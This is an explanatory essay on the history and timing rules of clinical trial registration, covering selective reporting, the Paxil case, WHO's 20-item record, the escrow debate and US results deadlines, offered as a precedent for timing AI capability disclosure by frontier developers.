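# Clinical Trial Registration Deadlines as a Precedent for the Timing of AI Capability Disclosure

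## What trial registration is and why its timing matters

Clinical trial registration means entering a medical study in a public database, with a description of its design, ideally before the study begins. Anyone who writes rules for it has to decide when a developer must reveal information that its competitors would like to have. A drug company that registers a trial early tells its rivals which compound it is testing and against which disease. If it registers late or not at all, doctors and patients may never learn that the trial took place. Companies, journal editors and regulators have argued about the right deadline since 2004 and have tried quite different ones. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), whose developers may know of dangerous abilities that nobody outside the company has seen.

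### Trials and registry entries

Drug developers test a new medicine in people in numbered phases. The University of North Carolina gives typical sizes in its *summary of the clinical trial phases*. Phase 1 trials check safety in 20 to 100 people over several months. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and researchers get a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 trials enrol 300 to 3,000 people for one to four years, and regulators usually base their approval decisions on them. Phase 4 trials, with several thousand participants, follow drugs already on sale.

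The sponsor is the company, university or agency responsible for a trial. Before the trial starts, its researchers write a protocol, the plan that fixes who may take part, what treatment each group gets and what the researchers will measure. They will judge the trial mainly by its primary outcome, which is one measurement or occasionally two. They choose the number of participants so that the trial can detect an effect on that outcome. Every other measurement is a secondary outcome. A properly specified primary outcome names both a measure and a time. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) gives the example "death at 180 days after the start of treatment".

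A trial registry, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, holds a short public extract of each trial's protocol. In its 2004 statement *Clinical Trial Registration*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) listed the minimum an entry should contain, including an identifying number, the treatments being compared, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the rules on who may join, the key dates, the target number of participants, the source of funding and a contact. An entry made at the start of a trial contains no results because none exist yet.

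### How selective reporting misleads

Selective reporting means publishing favourable trials or outcomes and leaving out the rest. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug that does nothing. In each trial, 100 patients take the drug and another 100 take a placebo, an inactive pill. About 40% recover whichever pill they take, but chance makes the drug look better in some trials and worse in others. The company publishes only the two trials in which the drug looked best.

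| Trials | Recovered on the drug | Recovered on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Two published | 91 of 200 (45.5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Eight unpublished | 309 of 800 (38.6%) | 330 of 800 (41.3%) |
| All ten | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

A doctor who combines the two articles sees a gain of 10.5 percentage points, which is statistically significant by the usual test, even though nobody falsified any numbers.

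Much the same can happen inside a single trial. If researchers measure seven outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The chance is somewhat lower in a real trial because outcomes tend to be correlated. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can choose one that looks significant only by luck.

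Antidepressants offer the best-documented real case, because companies must report all their phase 2 and 3 trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to win approval. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 37 trials of 12 older drugs, approved between 1987 and 2002, to be not positive, but the journals reported only four of them that way. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published literature overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third. According to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers those trials and 31 newer ones, ten negative trials became positive in print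 because their reports omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched primary and secondary ones.

Registration works as a remedy only if it happens before the results are known. A sponsor that has to register all ten trials before enrolling anyone cannot know which two will look good. A reader who later finds ten entries and two articles knows that eight trials are missing and can ask what happened to them. If the sponsor may wait for the data, it can register just the two, and the registry will match the journals. A primary outcome entered after the results are known is equally worthless as a check, since the sponsor can enter whichever measure came out best. Prospective registration (registration before the first participant enrols) does not make the sponsor report the eight missing results; that requires a separate reporting deadline.

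*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) gives evidence of how much difference registration makes in practice. It examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which were registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered before publication, only two (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers might have claimed success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the outcome.

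The contrast is weaker evidence for registration at the start than it first appears. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many investigators probably registered after enrolment had begun. Other research practices also changed over the same decades.

Turner and colleagues found a smaller improvement among four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013: journals accurately reported seven of 15 negative trials, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. They attribute much of the improvement to registration and reporting rules, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had as much effect. In their list of trials, eight of the 15 negative trials have a registry number, and all eight were published, although two appeared only in a pooled article with a favourable headline result. Six of the seven trials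 without a number were never published. Five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so publishing decisions about one drug may explain much of the difference between the two groups.

### When disclosure can fall due

Rule-makers can require disclosure at the start of a trial, at a fixed time after data collection, or when a product is approved. Disclosure at the start reveals the trial's design but no results. It is the only option that covers every trial before anyone knows its outcome, but it also gives competitors the earliest look at a company's plans.

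A deadline after data collection requires sponsors to report their results, including those for drugs that failed. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration* explains that in the United States, under a 2007 law and its later regulations, sponsors ordinarily have 12 months from the primary completion date. That is the day researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome.

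Disclosure at approval suits companies best, since by then the drug is on or near the market and rivals have less to gain from knowing about it, but it is worse for everyone else. Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, put the usual time from the first idea for a trial to an available treatment at 10 to 15 years. During that time other teams may repeat the same work and expose their own participants to a harm that somebody has already found. If the company abandons the drug, disclosure is never triggered. In 2005 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, suggested goals for a registry that included linking every trial begun to a reported outcome, and also providing results once a trial was complete and the product was available for prescription. These two goals conflict when a drug never reaches the pharmacy, because the first still calls for a reported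 outcome while the condition for the second is never met.

### From the 1997 law to the journal editors' rule

The first US federal law on registration was meant to help seriously ill people find trials to join, not to expose selective reporting. Section 113 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 (FDAMA) required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to build a public data bank of trials. The law covered only trials that tested whether drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions worked. Official guidance, printed with the statute in the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Section 113 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2002), gave sponsors until 21 days after a trial opened for enrolment to register it. The data bank could include results only with the sponsor's consent. A sponsor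 could also keep a trial out by certifying that disclosure would substantially interfere with enrolment, unless the government disagreed in writing. The statute had no similar exemption for competitive harm.

ClinicalTrials.gov opened on 29 February 2000 with over 4,000 studies, most sponsored by the NIH, according to the National Library of Medicine, which runs it. Guidance from 2002 asked for a trial's condition, treatment, locations and contact details, but did not list the primary outcome. Zarin and colleagues date the primary outcome field to October 2004, and companies could leave it blank. Until then, the registry could help patients find trials, but readers who suspected a sponsor of switching outcomes had little to check against.

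Trial registration became a public issue through a case about paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had approved it only for adults, but doctors could lawfully prescribe it to children. American doctors wrote about 2.1 million such prescriptions in 2002, according to the *Complaint* that New York Attorney General Eliot Spitzer filed in June 2004 when he sued GSK for fraud.

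Spitzer's account centred on three placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine in depressed children and adolescents. In study 377 paroxetine did no better than placebo on either primary outcome. In study 701 placebo did better than the drug. Study 329 had mixed results. Of the seven measures GSK had chosen beforehand, paroxetine failed to beat placebo on the two primary ones but beat it on three of the five secondary ones, and also on another measure added to the analysis. Across the three trials, certain possibly suicide-related behaviours were about twice as common on the drug as on placebo. CMAJ (2004), the Canadian medical journal, had already reported on a leaked internal company document from 1998, which set the aim of managing the data to "minimise any potential negative commercial impact". Study 329 was published in a journal in 2001. Studies 377 and 701 were still unpublished when Spitzer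 sued, though study 377 had been presented at a medical convention in 1999.

*Drug firm settles New York lawsuit over Paxil data* (American Medical News, 2004) reported that GSK called the accusations "unfounded". The company settled that August for $2.5 million. It had nevertheless told regulators that none of the three trials found paroxetine more effective than placebo overall. It gave the FDA the full reports in 2002, as part of an application to treat another childhood condition, and in June 2003 the FDA advised against using the drug for depressed children. The regulator therefore received the reports on studies 329 and 377 about four years after GSK's managers had approved them, and doctors waited longer. *New standard of disclosure* (Kondro, 2004) described the settlement's terms, which required GSK to keep a public register of its trials for ten years and post results within ten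 months of a drug's first marketing. These terms set disclosure at the approval stage and so had the weakness of that timing.

Correcting the published record took far longer than the lawsuit. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents. In 2015 independent researchers reanalysed study 329 and found the drug ineffective and unsafe for that age group. The journal attached a formal expression of concern to the 2001 article only in September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). If a public entry from the 1990s had named the two primary outcomes, any reader of the article could have seen at once that the drug had missed both.

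Journal editors moved faster than legislators. In 2004 the ICMJE, whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, announced that they would not consider a trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it at or before the start of enrolment. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register, and early safety studies such as phase 1 trials were exempt. The editors had no legal power over companies, but companies wanted to publish in their journals. A sponsor that had not registered a new trial by the start of enrolment could not meet the condition later.

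The editors expected sponsors to object that registration would destroy their competitive edge. They argued that greater public confidence in research would make up for the drawbacks of full disclosure, but did not estimate the size of either. Companies soon objected to the immediate release of five items in the standard entry, but they still registered their trials. Zarin and colleagues found that ClinicalTrials.gov entries rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, and that the number of industry treatment trials more than doubled, from 2,064 to 4,734. The primary outcome field was empty in 24% of the industry entries added in those months.

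### The counterpart in AI

The developer of a frontier AI model can likewise know the model's capabilities long before outsiders do. Its staff train the model, choose the tests, see the scores first and decide which to publish. They may also use the model inside the company (internal deployment) for some time before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Capability disclosure, meaning telling a regulator or the public what a model can do, especially anything dangerous, could therefore be required at several points. If disclosure is required only at public release, the rule doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company, much as a rule tied to approval doesn't cover an abandoned drug.

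## The dispute over what must be public before a trial starts

Drug companies accepted early registration fairly quickly, but they fought for longer over what an entry should reveal. Between 2004 and 2006, the World Health Organization (WHO) developed a standard record of 20 items for trials everywhere. Companies wanted the right to withhold five of these items from the public, if necessary until a regulator had approved the drug. For a time WHO seemed ready to allow some delay, but in May 2006 it decided that all 20 items must be public from the time of registration.

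### The 20-item record

WHO worked out the contents of the record at a meeting on 25–27 April 2005 with journal editors, drug companies and the two main registries. Krleža-Jerić, a Canadian research official who described the negotiations later that year, sorted the items into one identifying number, nine administrative details and ten descriptions of the trial. The administrative details include the sponsor, funding source, contacts and dates. The descriptions include the disease, who may join, the treatments being compared and what the researchers will measure.

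WHO's draft instructions, printed in Cancer World's *A trial of strength* (2006), told sponsors to describe the treatment in every arm of a study, with details such as dose and duration. Sponsors were also to specify outcomes precisely, such as "Beck depression score" at 6, 12 and 18 weeks rather than just "depression". The instructions required less detail about a drug's identity. For an unregistered drug, a sponsor could enter its own serial number instead of a chemical name. A rival would then learn that the company was testing something against a disease, but not necessarily which molecule it was.

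Some researchers thought 20 items were too few. The Ottawa Group, which grew out of a conference in that city in October 2004, set out its principles in the Ottawa Statement, published as Krleža-Jerić, Chan and colleagues (2005), *Principles for international registration of protocol information and results from human trials*. The group asked sponsors to publish the protocol details of every trial at the start, any amendments along the way and the results at the end. More than 100 people and organisations had endorsed the statement by October 2005, but no drug company had. Krleža-Jerić called the companies' absence unexpected, since signing did not oblige anyone to apply the principles immediately. WHO asked for less, and 15 of the 20 items in its record resembled what the companies had offered in January 2005.

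### What the five disputed items reveal

The other five items were the scientific title, the intervention (the treatment being tested), the target sample size, the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes. Together they nearly summarize the sponsor's plan for the drug. The table shows examples from an invented breast cancer trial.

| Disputed item | Invented entry | What a rival could learn |
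|---|---|---|
| Scientific title | Randomised trial of XB-12 added to hormone therapy in advanced breast cancer | The drug, disease and design in one line |
| Intervention | XB-12, 50 mg daily, plus hormone therapy, compared with placebo plus hormone therapy | Which compound has got this far, at what dose, and which existing treatment it has to improve on |
| Target sample size | 770 | How large a benefit the sponsor hopes for, and roughly what the trial will cost |
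| Primary outcome | Share of patients whose tumours have shrunk at 24 weeks | The main claim the sponsor wants to make, and how soon it can make it |
| Key secondary outcomes | Survival at three years; heart damage at one year | Further claims it may make, and the side effects it is watching for |

The sample size looks the least revealing of the five, but a statistician can work backwards from it to the benefit the sponsor hopes for. For a trial with two equal groups and a yes-or-no outcome, a standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

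n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates that the sponsor expects without and with the new drug. The figure 7.85 reflects two conventions, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of the expected size. Suppose that tumours shrink in 40% of patients on hormone therapy alone. A sponsor that hopes for 50% with the new drug needs 385 patients in each group, or 770 in all. If it hoped for only 45%, it would need about 3,060 patients, and for 60% it would need about 190. A rival that knows the 40% figure and reads "770" can guess that the sponsor is planning on a gain of about ten percentage points.

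Krleža-Jerić considered what a reader would learn from an entry for an imaginary breast cancer study that gave only the undisputed items. These were a brief title, the condition, the main criteria for joining, the type of study and its recruitment status. For the trial in the table, such an entry would show that a named company was recruiting women with advanced breast cancer into a randomised trial, but not what the women would take or how the researchers would judge whether it worked. Krleža-Jerić accepted that this might be enough to recruit participants, but thought it would make registration meaningless to the public.

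A registry entry stripped of key details would also stop readers from counting unpublished trials. If a company registers ten depression trials without naming the drug, and later publishes two articles about one drug, readers cannot tell whether the other eight tested the same drug. They also cannot tell whether a published article switched the trial's primary outcome.

Secondary outcomes matter most for safety. At an Institute of Medicine workshop on registries on 27 June 2005, Deborah Zarin, the director of ClinicalTrials.gov, gave the example of Paxil and suicidal behaviour. If trials measured such behaviour only as a secondary outcome, and registries left secondary outcomes out, a researcher reviewing the drug would not know how many trials had measured it (*Content of a Clinical Trial Registry*, National Academies Press).

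### Industry's case and the replies

Companies set out a common position in January 2005 through four trade associations, one each for Europe, the United States and Japan and one for the industry worldwide. The text appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information* (2006). Companies promised to register all their trials, except exploratory ones, within 21 days of the start of enrolment. Each public entry would give patients enough information to find a trial and ask to join it. It would say whether the treatment was a drug or a vaccine, for instance, but it did not have to name the treatment or list the trial's outcomes or sample size. Companies promised to post results only for drugs that reached the market, generally within a year of first approval and sale. For failed drugs, they only encouraged one another to post results that had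 "significant medical importance".

Exploratory trials are early studies that generate ideas for later trials to test. Industry representatives at the workshop wanted to leave them out of public registration because they give no firm answers and about 90% of the compounds they test fail in development. They also worried that entries for small, short studies of healthy volunteers would mislead patients about how many trials they could join. Robert Temple of the FDA replied that phase 2 trials are mostly well designed and often form part of the critical evidence on a drug. The journal editors made a concession for trials that fall between safety studies and large, decisive ones. Harold Sox, who edited *Annals of Internal Medicine*, explained that public registration might slow innovation in these trials, so each editor would decide case by case whether a sponsor had a sound reason not to register.

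In September 2005 the trade associations broadly adopted WHO's 20 items but, according to Cancer World, still argued that sponsors should be able to delay the five sensitive ones until the drug won approval. Companies insisted that they would seldom use this option. Annetta Beauregard of Eli Lilly told the June workshop that in most cases every field would be online before the first patient enrolled. Rockhold and Krall (2006), two GSK executives, wrote in their letter *Clinical Trials Registration* that their company made an exception for only one item, in some early-phase trials. If exceptions were really that rare, the option to delay would have kept little from the public, but most companies would also have had little use for it.

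In a letter to WHO on 30 September, the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO, 2005) argued that the five items could show competitors what a company was working on and let them copy a whole research programme, which would discourage investment. More than 85% of BIO's members had fewer than 100 employees, and the average product took 15 years and often hundreds of millions of dollars to bring to market.

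BIO also described the five items as going beyond what US law required, which was not quite right. The National Academies Press' *Current Registry Activities* lists the intervention among the fields that ClinicalTrials.gov required for trials in serious or life-threatening diseases. Companies running cancer trials, for example, had therefore been required to disclose the treatment since 2000, although some did so with vague entries.

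Alan Breier, Eli Lilly's chief medical officer, described a more specific case to the workshop. A selective estrogen receptor modulator (a drug that imitates estrogen in some tissues and blocks it in others) was in phase 3 testing. The programme would take six years and cost more than $100 million, and the sponsor could have designed it in several ways and aimed it at different conditions. Breier argued that if the sponsor posted its full plan at the start, patients and doctors would gain nothing, because more than six years would pass before anyone could prescribe the drug. But a rival, he said, could copy the plan and perhaps reach the market first.

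Jeffrey Drazen, the editor-in-chief of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that a competitor could not design a trial that gave the answer any sooner and "will always be behind." This is a good reply if the disease dictates how long a trial must last. A company that copies a six-year trial one year after it starts will finish a year later if both recruit at the same speed. The reply is weaker if a larger company already has a similar compound ready for phase 3. That company could run its trial at more hospitals, recruit faster and make up the lost year, without having to work out which disease and outcome to target. Breier's example was about that choice of design, which Drazen did not address. But Breier described a possibility, not an actual case of copying.

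Companies also argued that secrecy would not harm participants. BIO pointed out that anyone considering a trial learns the relevant details during informed consent, when researchers explain the study before a person agrees to join. Patty Delaney, who worked on cancer at the FDA and had taken part in a trial, thought this meant the details would not stay secret. The doctors who run a trial sign confidentiality agreements, but participants can tell anyone they like. Delaney said "that secret is blown" once she goes online and describes the trial to the International Myeloma Foundation.

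Patients were already sharing information about trials. Jan, a German leukaemia patient, told Cancer World that users of an unofficial patients' website had known about dasatinib, a new drug from Bristol-Myers Squibb, more or less since its first human trial. Humphreys, in *Clinical trials initiative*, added that information on some exploratory trials was available for a fee. Participants know which drug they are taking and what the researchers hope it will do, though they may not know the target sample size or every secondary outcome. A company that pays staff to follow its competitors can find this information much more easily than a doctor who does not know that the trial exists.

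Alfred Sandrock, a vice president at the biotechnology company Biogen Idec, responded to the worry about outcomes by suggesting that a company could name a novel measure without explaining how to carry it out. For a trial in a degenerative brain disease, the entry might give the outcome as the 12-month change in regional brain atrophy on MRI scans. It would leave out the methods for taking the scans, dividing up the image and analysing the data. Without those details, a competitor could not easily run a trial with the same outcome. Sandrock added that phase 3 trials mostly use standard outcomes such as survival, which are "hardly a trade secret".

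This was Sandrock's personal view, and it differed from the position of the industry's association, BIO. James Mullen, Biogen Idec's chief executive and the chairman of BIO's board, argued in submitted comments that sponsors did not need to disclose trials of unapproved products at all.

Sandrock's solution also has a drawback for readers. If an entry leaves out the method of analysis, researchers can still try several methods and report whichever result looks best. Readers could tell from the entry if a sponsor had replaced brain atrophy with memory scores, but not if it had changed how it calculated atrophy. Temple thought readers needed the whole protocol, the statistical plan and every amendment, far more than WHO's 20 items.

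BIO's other objection concerned patents. An inventor can patent only something new, so examiners compare each application with what is already public, known as prior art. BIO feared that a registry entry for a new use, formulation or dosing schedule could arguably count as prior art, and might then block a patent that the company applied for after the trial had shown that the idea worked.

A company can usually avoid this problem by applying for the patent before it registers the trial. But a patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, so a company that applies three years earlier also loses its protection three years earlier. As Guy Willis, a spokesman for the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), told Humphreys, "The later you patent, the later your patent expires." So the objection was partly about how much a patent would be worth,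 not only whether a company could get one. The objection is weaker for new molecules, which companies usually patent before they test them in people.

Much of the argument was about what a registry is for. Breier thought that trial information mattered to patients when a doctor had to decide whether to prescribe, so publication could wait until the drug was on sale. Rockhold and Krall argued similarly that results, not protocol summaries, can affect patient care. Krleža-Jerić (2006) answered in *Author's Reply* that readers cannot know which results are missing if they don't know what the researchers set out to study. Krleža-Jerić had the better argument, as the case of GSK's study 329 shows.

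### The escrow proposal

The obvious compromise was escrow, in which a sponsor deposits information with a trusted body that keeps it sealed until a set date or event. Drazen called it a "lockbox" and told the workshop that it had come up in the editors' talks with commercial sponsors. Versions of the idea differed, but a trial would have passed through roughly these steps:

1. The sponsor would hand over all 20 items. WHO's proposal in 2005 was that no trial could get its identifying number without them. The registry would publish at least 15 and seal any of the five that the sponsor considered sensitive. In their January position, companies suggested that an independent third party might hold the sealed part.
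2. A few outsiders could look inside. Journal editors would see the sealed items when researchers submitted an article, and could check whether the outcomes in the article matched the original ones. Regulators and ethics committees would have the details anyway, since they review the protocol.
3. A later event would open the record to everyone. The industry's September position tied this to the drug's approval. Frank Rockhold of GSK spoke at the workshop of masking data only until the end of the trial. In early 2006 Cancer World thought that WHO might accept a delay of six months or a year.
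4. Somebody would have to approve each delay, but the parties never agreed who. Krleža-Jerić raised the question in 2005, and at GSK the answer was its own chief medical officer, Ronald Krall.

Companies pointed to a working model in Europe. Since May 2004, sponsors had entered their European drug trials in a database called EudraCT. Regulators could read an entry as soon as the sponsor submitted it, while the public would see some fields once the product won approval.

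Escrow would have kept a sponsor from rewriting its primary outcome after seeing the data, because someone else would have held an earlier copy. But an editor would have opened that copy only if somebody submitted an article, so trials that nobody wrote up would have stayed hidden. Opening the record when a drug was approved would not have exposed trials of abandoned drugs, which by the industry representatives' figure made up about 90% of the compounds in exploratory trials.

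Sox also objected to the length of the delay, arguing that six years or more was too long. Researchers who combine the evidence on a treatment need to know about unfinished trials so that they can at least guess how the results might change their conclusions. Breier replied that journal editors would have access throughout. That would help editors check an article, but it would not help with reviews of a whole field, which other people usually write.

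Drazen asked the patient representatives for their views, and most favoured limited shielding because they wanted companies to keep developing new treatments. Sharon Terry of the Genetic Alliance, a coalition of patient groups, liked that a lockbox would make companies feel safe while still letting someone check later that they had run the trial properly. However, Terry said that much of the information had to be public from the start and that all of it should be eventually. Myrl Weinberg of the National Health Council disliked the word "lockbox" because it did not inspire trust, and wanted to know exactly what sponsors would hold back and when they would release it. Marjorie Speers, who headed a body that accredits research protection programmes, thought that if registries depended on companies' goodwill, they would have to accept that some information was proprietary.

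Cancer patients had more to lose from delay, and their organisations were less willing to accept it. The European Cancer Patient Coalition argued that a phase 1 trial may be a patient's last option. It wanted public information on these trials to include the intervention and the expected outcomes, which companies wanted the right to withhold. Jan, the leukaemia patient, had joined an early trial of 20 patients that combined imatinib, then known only as STI-571, with another drug. Five years later, Jan was in complete remission. Beat Widler of the drug company Roche doubted that a registry would help such patients, because phase 1 trials start almost as soon as they are approved and end before a patient can find them. Widler thought a simple notice that a promising treatment existed would help more than 20 fields of information about a trial's design.

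GSK came to oppose escrow for a different reason. Rockhold and Krall thought an elaborate system made no sense for so few items in so few trials, and proposed that everyone review the actual number of delays after 12 to 18 months. Until then, companies would have approved their own exceptions.

### WHO's decision

WHO first opened a forum on its website and asked the objectors for precise examples of how disclosure could damage commercial confidentiality or intellectual property. It had not yet decided whether to allow delayed disclosure. Cancer World quoted its view that the open issue was "the timing of disclosure, not whether to disclose". Ida Sim, who coordinated the project, said WHO might not get complete openness at first but could always extend the policy later.

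The companies' submissions largely repeated their earlier case. *Registering transparency*, a history of the WHO project, describes two of them. In January 2006, GSK warned that others might copy innovative ideas and urged WHO to concentrate on results. Two months later, the American trade association made a similar point about results and asked WHO to consider what transparency would cost everyone involved. Sim and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* that the arguments for delay were "neither convincing nor compelling" because the objectors had given no concrete examples of harm.

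After a final meeting with all sides on 26 April, WHO announced on 19 May 2006 that sponsors should register every trial before enrolling anyone, and that registries should publish all 20 items immediately. Fleck's *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* reports that WHO had concluded nothing less would ensure transparency and meet researchers' ethical duties to patients and participants. WHO treated disclosure as something sponsors owed to trial participants, rather than as a public benefit to be weighed against commercial cost. Companies had not given it strong enough evidence to justify an exception.

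The decision went further than the companies had feared by covering all trials, including the earliest ones in healthy volunteers. As late as October 2005, WHO's proposal had left out exploratory studies. David Korn of the Association of American Medical Colleges told Humphreys that including them was a "bold" and "frankly unexpected" move, and predicted strong resistance if WHO required the full record for early trials.

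WHO's standard was voluntary, and in practice it relied on journals that refused to publish unregistered trials. Iain Chalmers, who advised the project, had already told *Cancer World* that WHO could try to persuade companies but lacked the power to make them comply. Others doubted that journals had enough power either. In *Giving patients better access to trial information* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2006), Kathy Redmond, the editor of *Cancer World*, said that the journals' policy affected academic researchers more than drug companies. Karen Carey Hazell, an Australian consumer representative, expected that governments would eventually have to make registration compulsory or penalise manufacturers that did not register.

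Industry responses differed. Harvey Bale, who directed the IFPMA, told Humphreys that WHO's position reflected the views of some of those involved but was "not a consensus". The federation would keep talking to WHO and developing its own trial website. GSK said it would register all its phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers, although its head of research policy, Andrew Freeman, still thought that early disclosure could, in rare cases, prevent a patent or reveal new ways of assessing a drug. Even before the decision, Roche had promised to provide all 20 items by March 2006. Widler explained that writing only "investigation drug" in an entry "hides the purpose of the whole exercise".

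The trade associations moved partway towards WHO's position over the next few years. EFPIA's *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information* (2009), an update of the four associations' statement, no longer exempted exploratory trials in patients and adopted the 20-item record as its aim. But companies could still register a trial up to 21 days after enrolment began. In exceptional cases, they could also still delay disclosing the same five items until a regulator in any country first approved the drug for the condition under study. The statement set no specific date for disclosing those items if no regulator ever approved the drug.

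## The American deadline for results and the permitted delays

WHO could only urge sponsors to register their trials. In September 2007, the US Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and set a legal deadline for reporting their results, through Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA). Congress left several questions to the Department of Health and Human Services, which answered them nine years later in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). This regulation, usually called the Final Rule, took effect on 18 January 2017. Under the law and the rule together, the public can see the design of a drug trial within weeks of its start, but the maker of a new drug can withhold the results until about three years after it has collected the main data.

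### Covered trials and ordinary deadlines

The requirements apply to most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates. The regulation *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016) sets the current test for drug trials. To be covered, a trial must assign participants to a treatment according to a protocol, be in a phase other than phase 1, and have a link to the United States. One American hospital is enough of a link, as is a drug made in the United States and exported for the study, or an FDA file number for testing an investigational drug.

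Sponsors had been unsure whether the law covered trials with only one group of patients. *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016) explained that the rule covers these trials if the researchers chose an outcome in advance.

The exemption for phase 1 is the largest difference from WHO's standard, which covers every trial. An American company can keep its first tests of a drug in people off the registry, even if they reveal a serious harm. In 2016 the NIH partly closed this gap with a separate policy for the trials it funds, including phase 1 trials and studies of surgery or behavioural treatments. The policy does not cover trials that companies pay for themselves.

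A covered drug trial has four ordinary deadlines:

| Step | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the registration | Sponsor | 21 days after the first participant enrols |
| Publish the registration | NIH | 30 days after the sponsor submits it |
| Submit the results | Sponsor | One year after the primary completion date |
| Publish the results | NIH | 30 days after the sponsor submits them |

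A sponsor may hand its duties to the trial's principal investigator if the investigator runs the trial, controls the data and has the right to publish them.

American law has never required prospective registration. A sponsor that used all 21 days the law allows after the first participant enrolls would comply with the law but break the journal editors' rule. The delay rarely matters for selective reporting, because few trials can produce a meaningful result in three weeks.

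Drug companies cannot withhold the five items they had disputed with WHO, which are all compulsory for trials that began on or after 18 January 2017. A company can still use a code for a drug that has no generic name. Robert Temple of the FDA had wanted readers to have the full protocol and statistical plan, but sponsors need to submit these only with the results. Readers can then check whether the researchers analysed the data as planned, but they cannot see the plan while the trial is running.

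The results deadline runs from the primary completion date even if the sponsor stopped the trial early. A trial with several primary outcomes reaches this date when the final data for all of them have been collected. Secondary outcomes can take longer, so the sponsor must report each one within a year of collecting the final data for it. Congress had allowed the department to lengthen the ordinary deadline to 18 months. The department kept it at 12 and preferred to let sponsors report slow outcomes separately rather than delay all the results.

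Sponsors report results in tables that give the number of people who started and finished the trial, their characteristics, the outcomes, the serious harms and the deaths. NIH staff check the tables for obvious mistakes, such as an average age of 624 years. Until the rule changed, NIH did not publish results that failed these checks. It must now publish results within 30 days even if they fail, with a disclaimer if necessary, so a sponsor cannot keep its results from the public by submitting a defective record.

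### Results from products that never reach the market

In the 2007 law, Congress required results from trials of approved products but let the department decide whether to require them for unapproved ones. This left a large gap, because a company could abandon a failed drug and never report the results.

In 2014 the department proposed closing the gap, and it received nearly 900 comments on the whole draft. Supporters of the change wanted to prevent researchers from repeating failed or harmful trials. They also said that ethics committees and prospective participants needed results from similar products to judge the risks of a new study. One commenter pointed out that doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

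Opponents replied that publishing results for products still under development could weaken the incentive to invest in innovative research. They argued that the public would gain little, because nobody could use the products yet. Some made this argument about devices in particular. Others raised legal objections based on trade secrets, which the department also rejected.

The Department of Health and Human Services was unconvinced, partly because none of the objectors had identified specific results that would be valuable to a competitor. WHO had complained of the same lack of examples ten years earlier. The lack of examples is a fair reason to doubt that the harm is common, but it does not show that the harm never happens, because a company may be reluctant to explain in a public comment what a rival could exploit.

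Some commenters proposed that sponsors report results only for abandoned products, which would have protected companies' current projects. The department found three problems with this. Doctors and researchers would still see a biased selection of results. Only the sponsor knows whether it has abandoned a product. And companies often suspend work on a drug and resume it later, or sell it to another company, so results could stay hidden for a long time without anyone declaring the product abandoned. The department also refused to let sponsors report only a few main outcomes or black out parts of the results, because that would have allowed selective reporting in the registry itself.

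The final rule therefore requires results even if the sponsor never seeks approval. This requirement applies to trials with a primary completion date on or after 18 January 2017. The department exempted earlier trials if the product was not yet approved when the trial finished. In 2020 a federal court in New York rejected this exemption for products that later won approval.

### Certifying a delay

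As a concession to companies, the department allowed them to file a certification of delay. If a sponsor files one on ClinicalTrials.gov before its results are due, the one-year deadline no longer applies. One version is for products that the FDA has not approved for any use, and another is for new uses of products already on the market. A sponsor that qualifies for neither can ask the NIH for an extension for "good cause".

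| | Initial approval | New use | Good cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The sponsor of a trial whose product had no FDA approval before the primary completion date | A manufacturer that sponsors a trial of its own approved product | Any sponsor with results due |
| What it must state | That it will continue development and is seeking, or may later seek, approval | That it has applied for approval of the new use, or will do so within a year | A specific reason and an expected date |
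| Who decides | The sponsor | The sponsor | The NIH |
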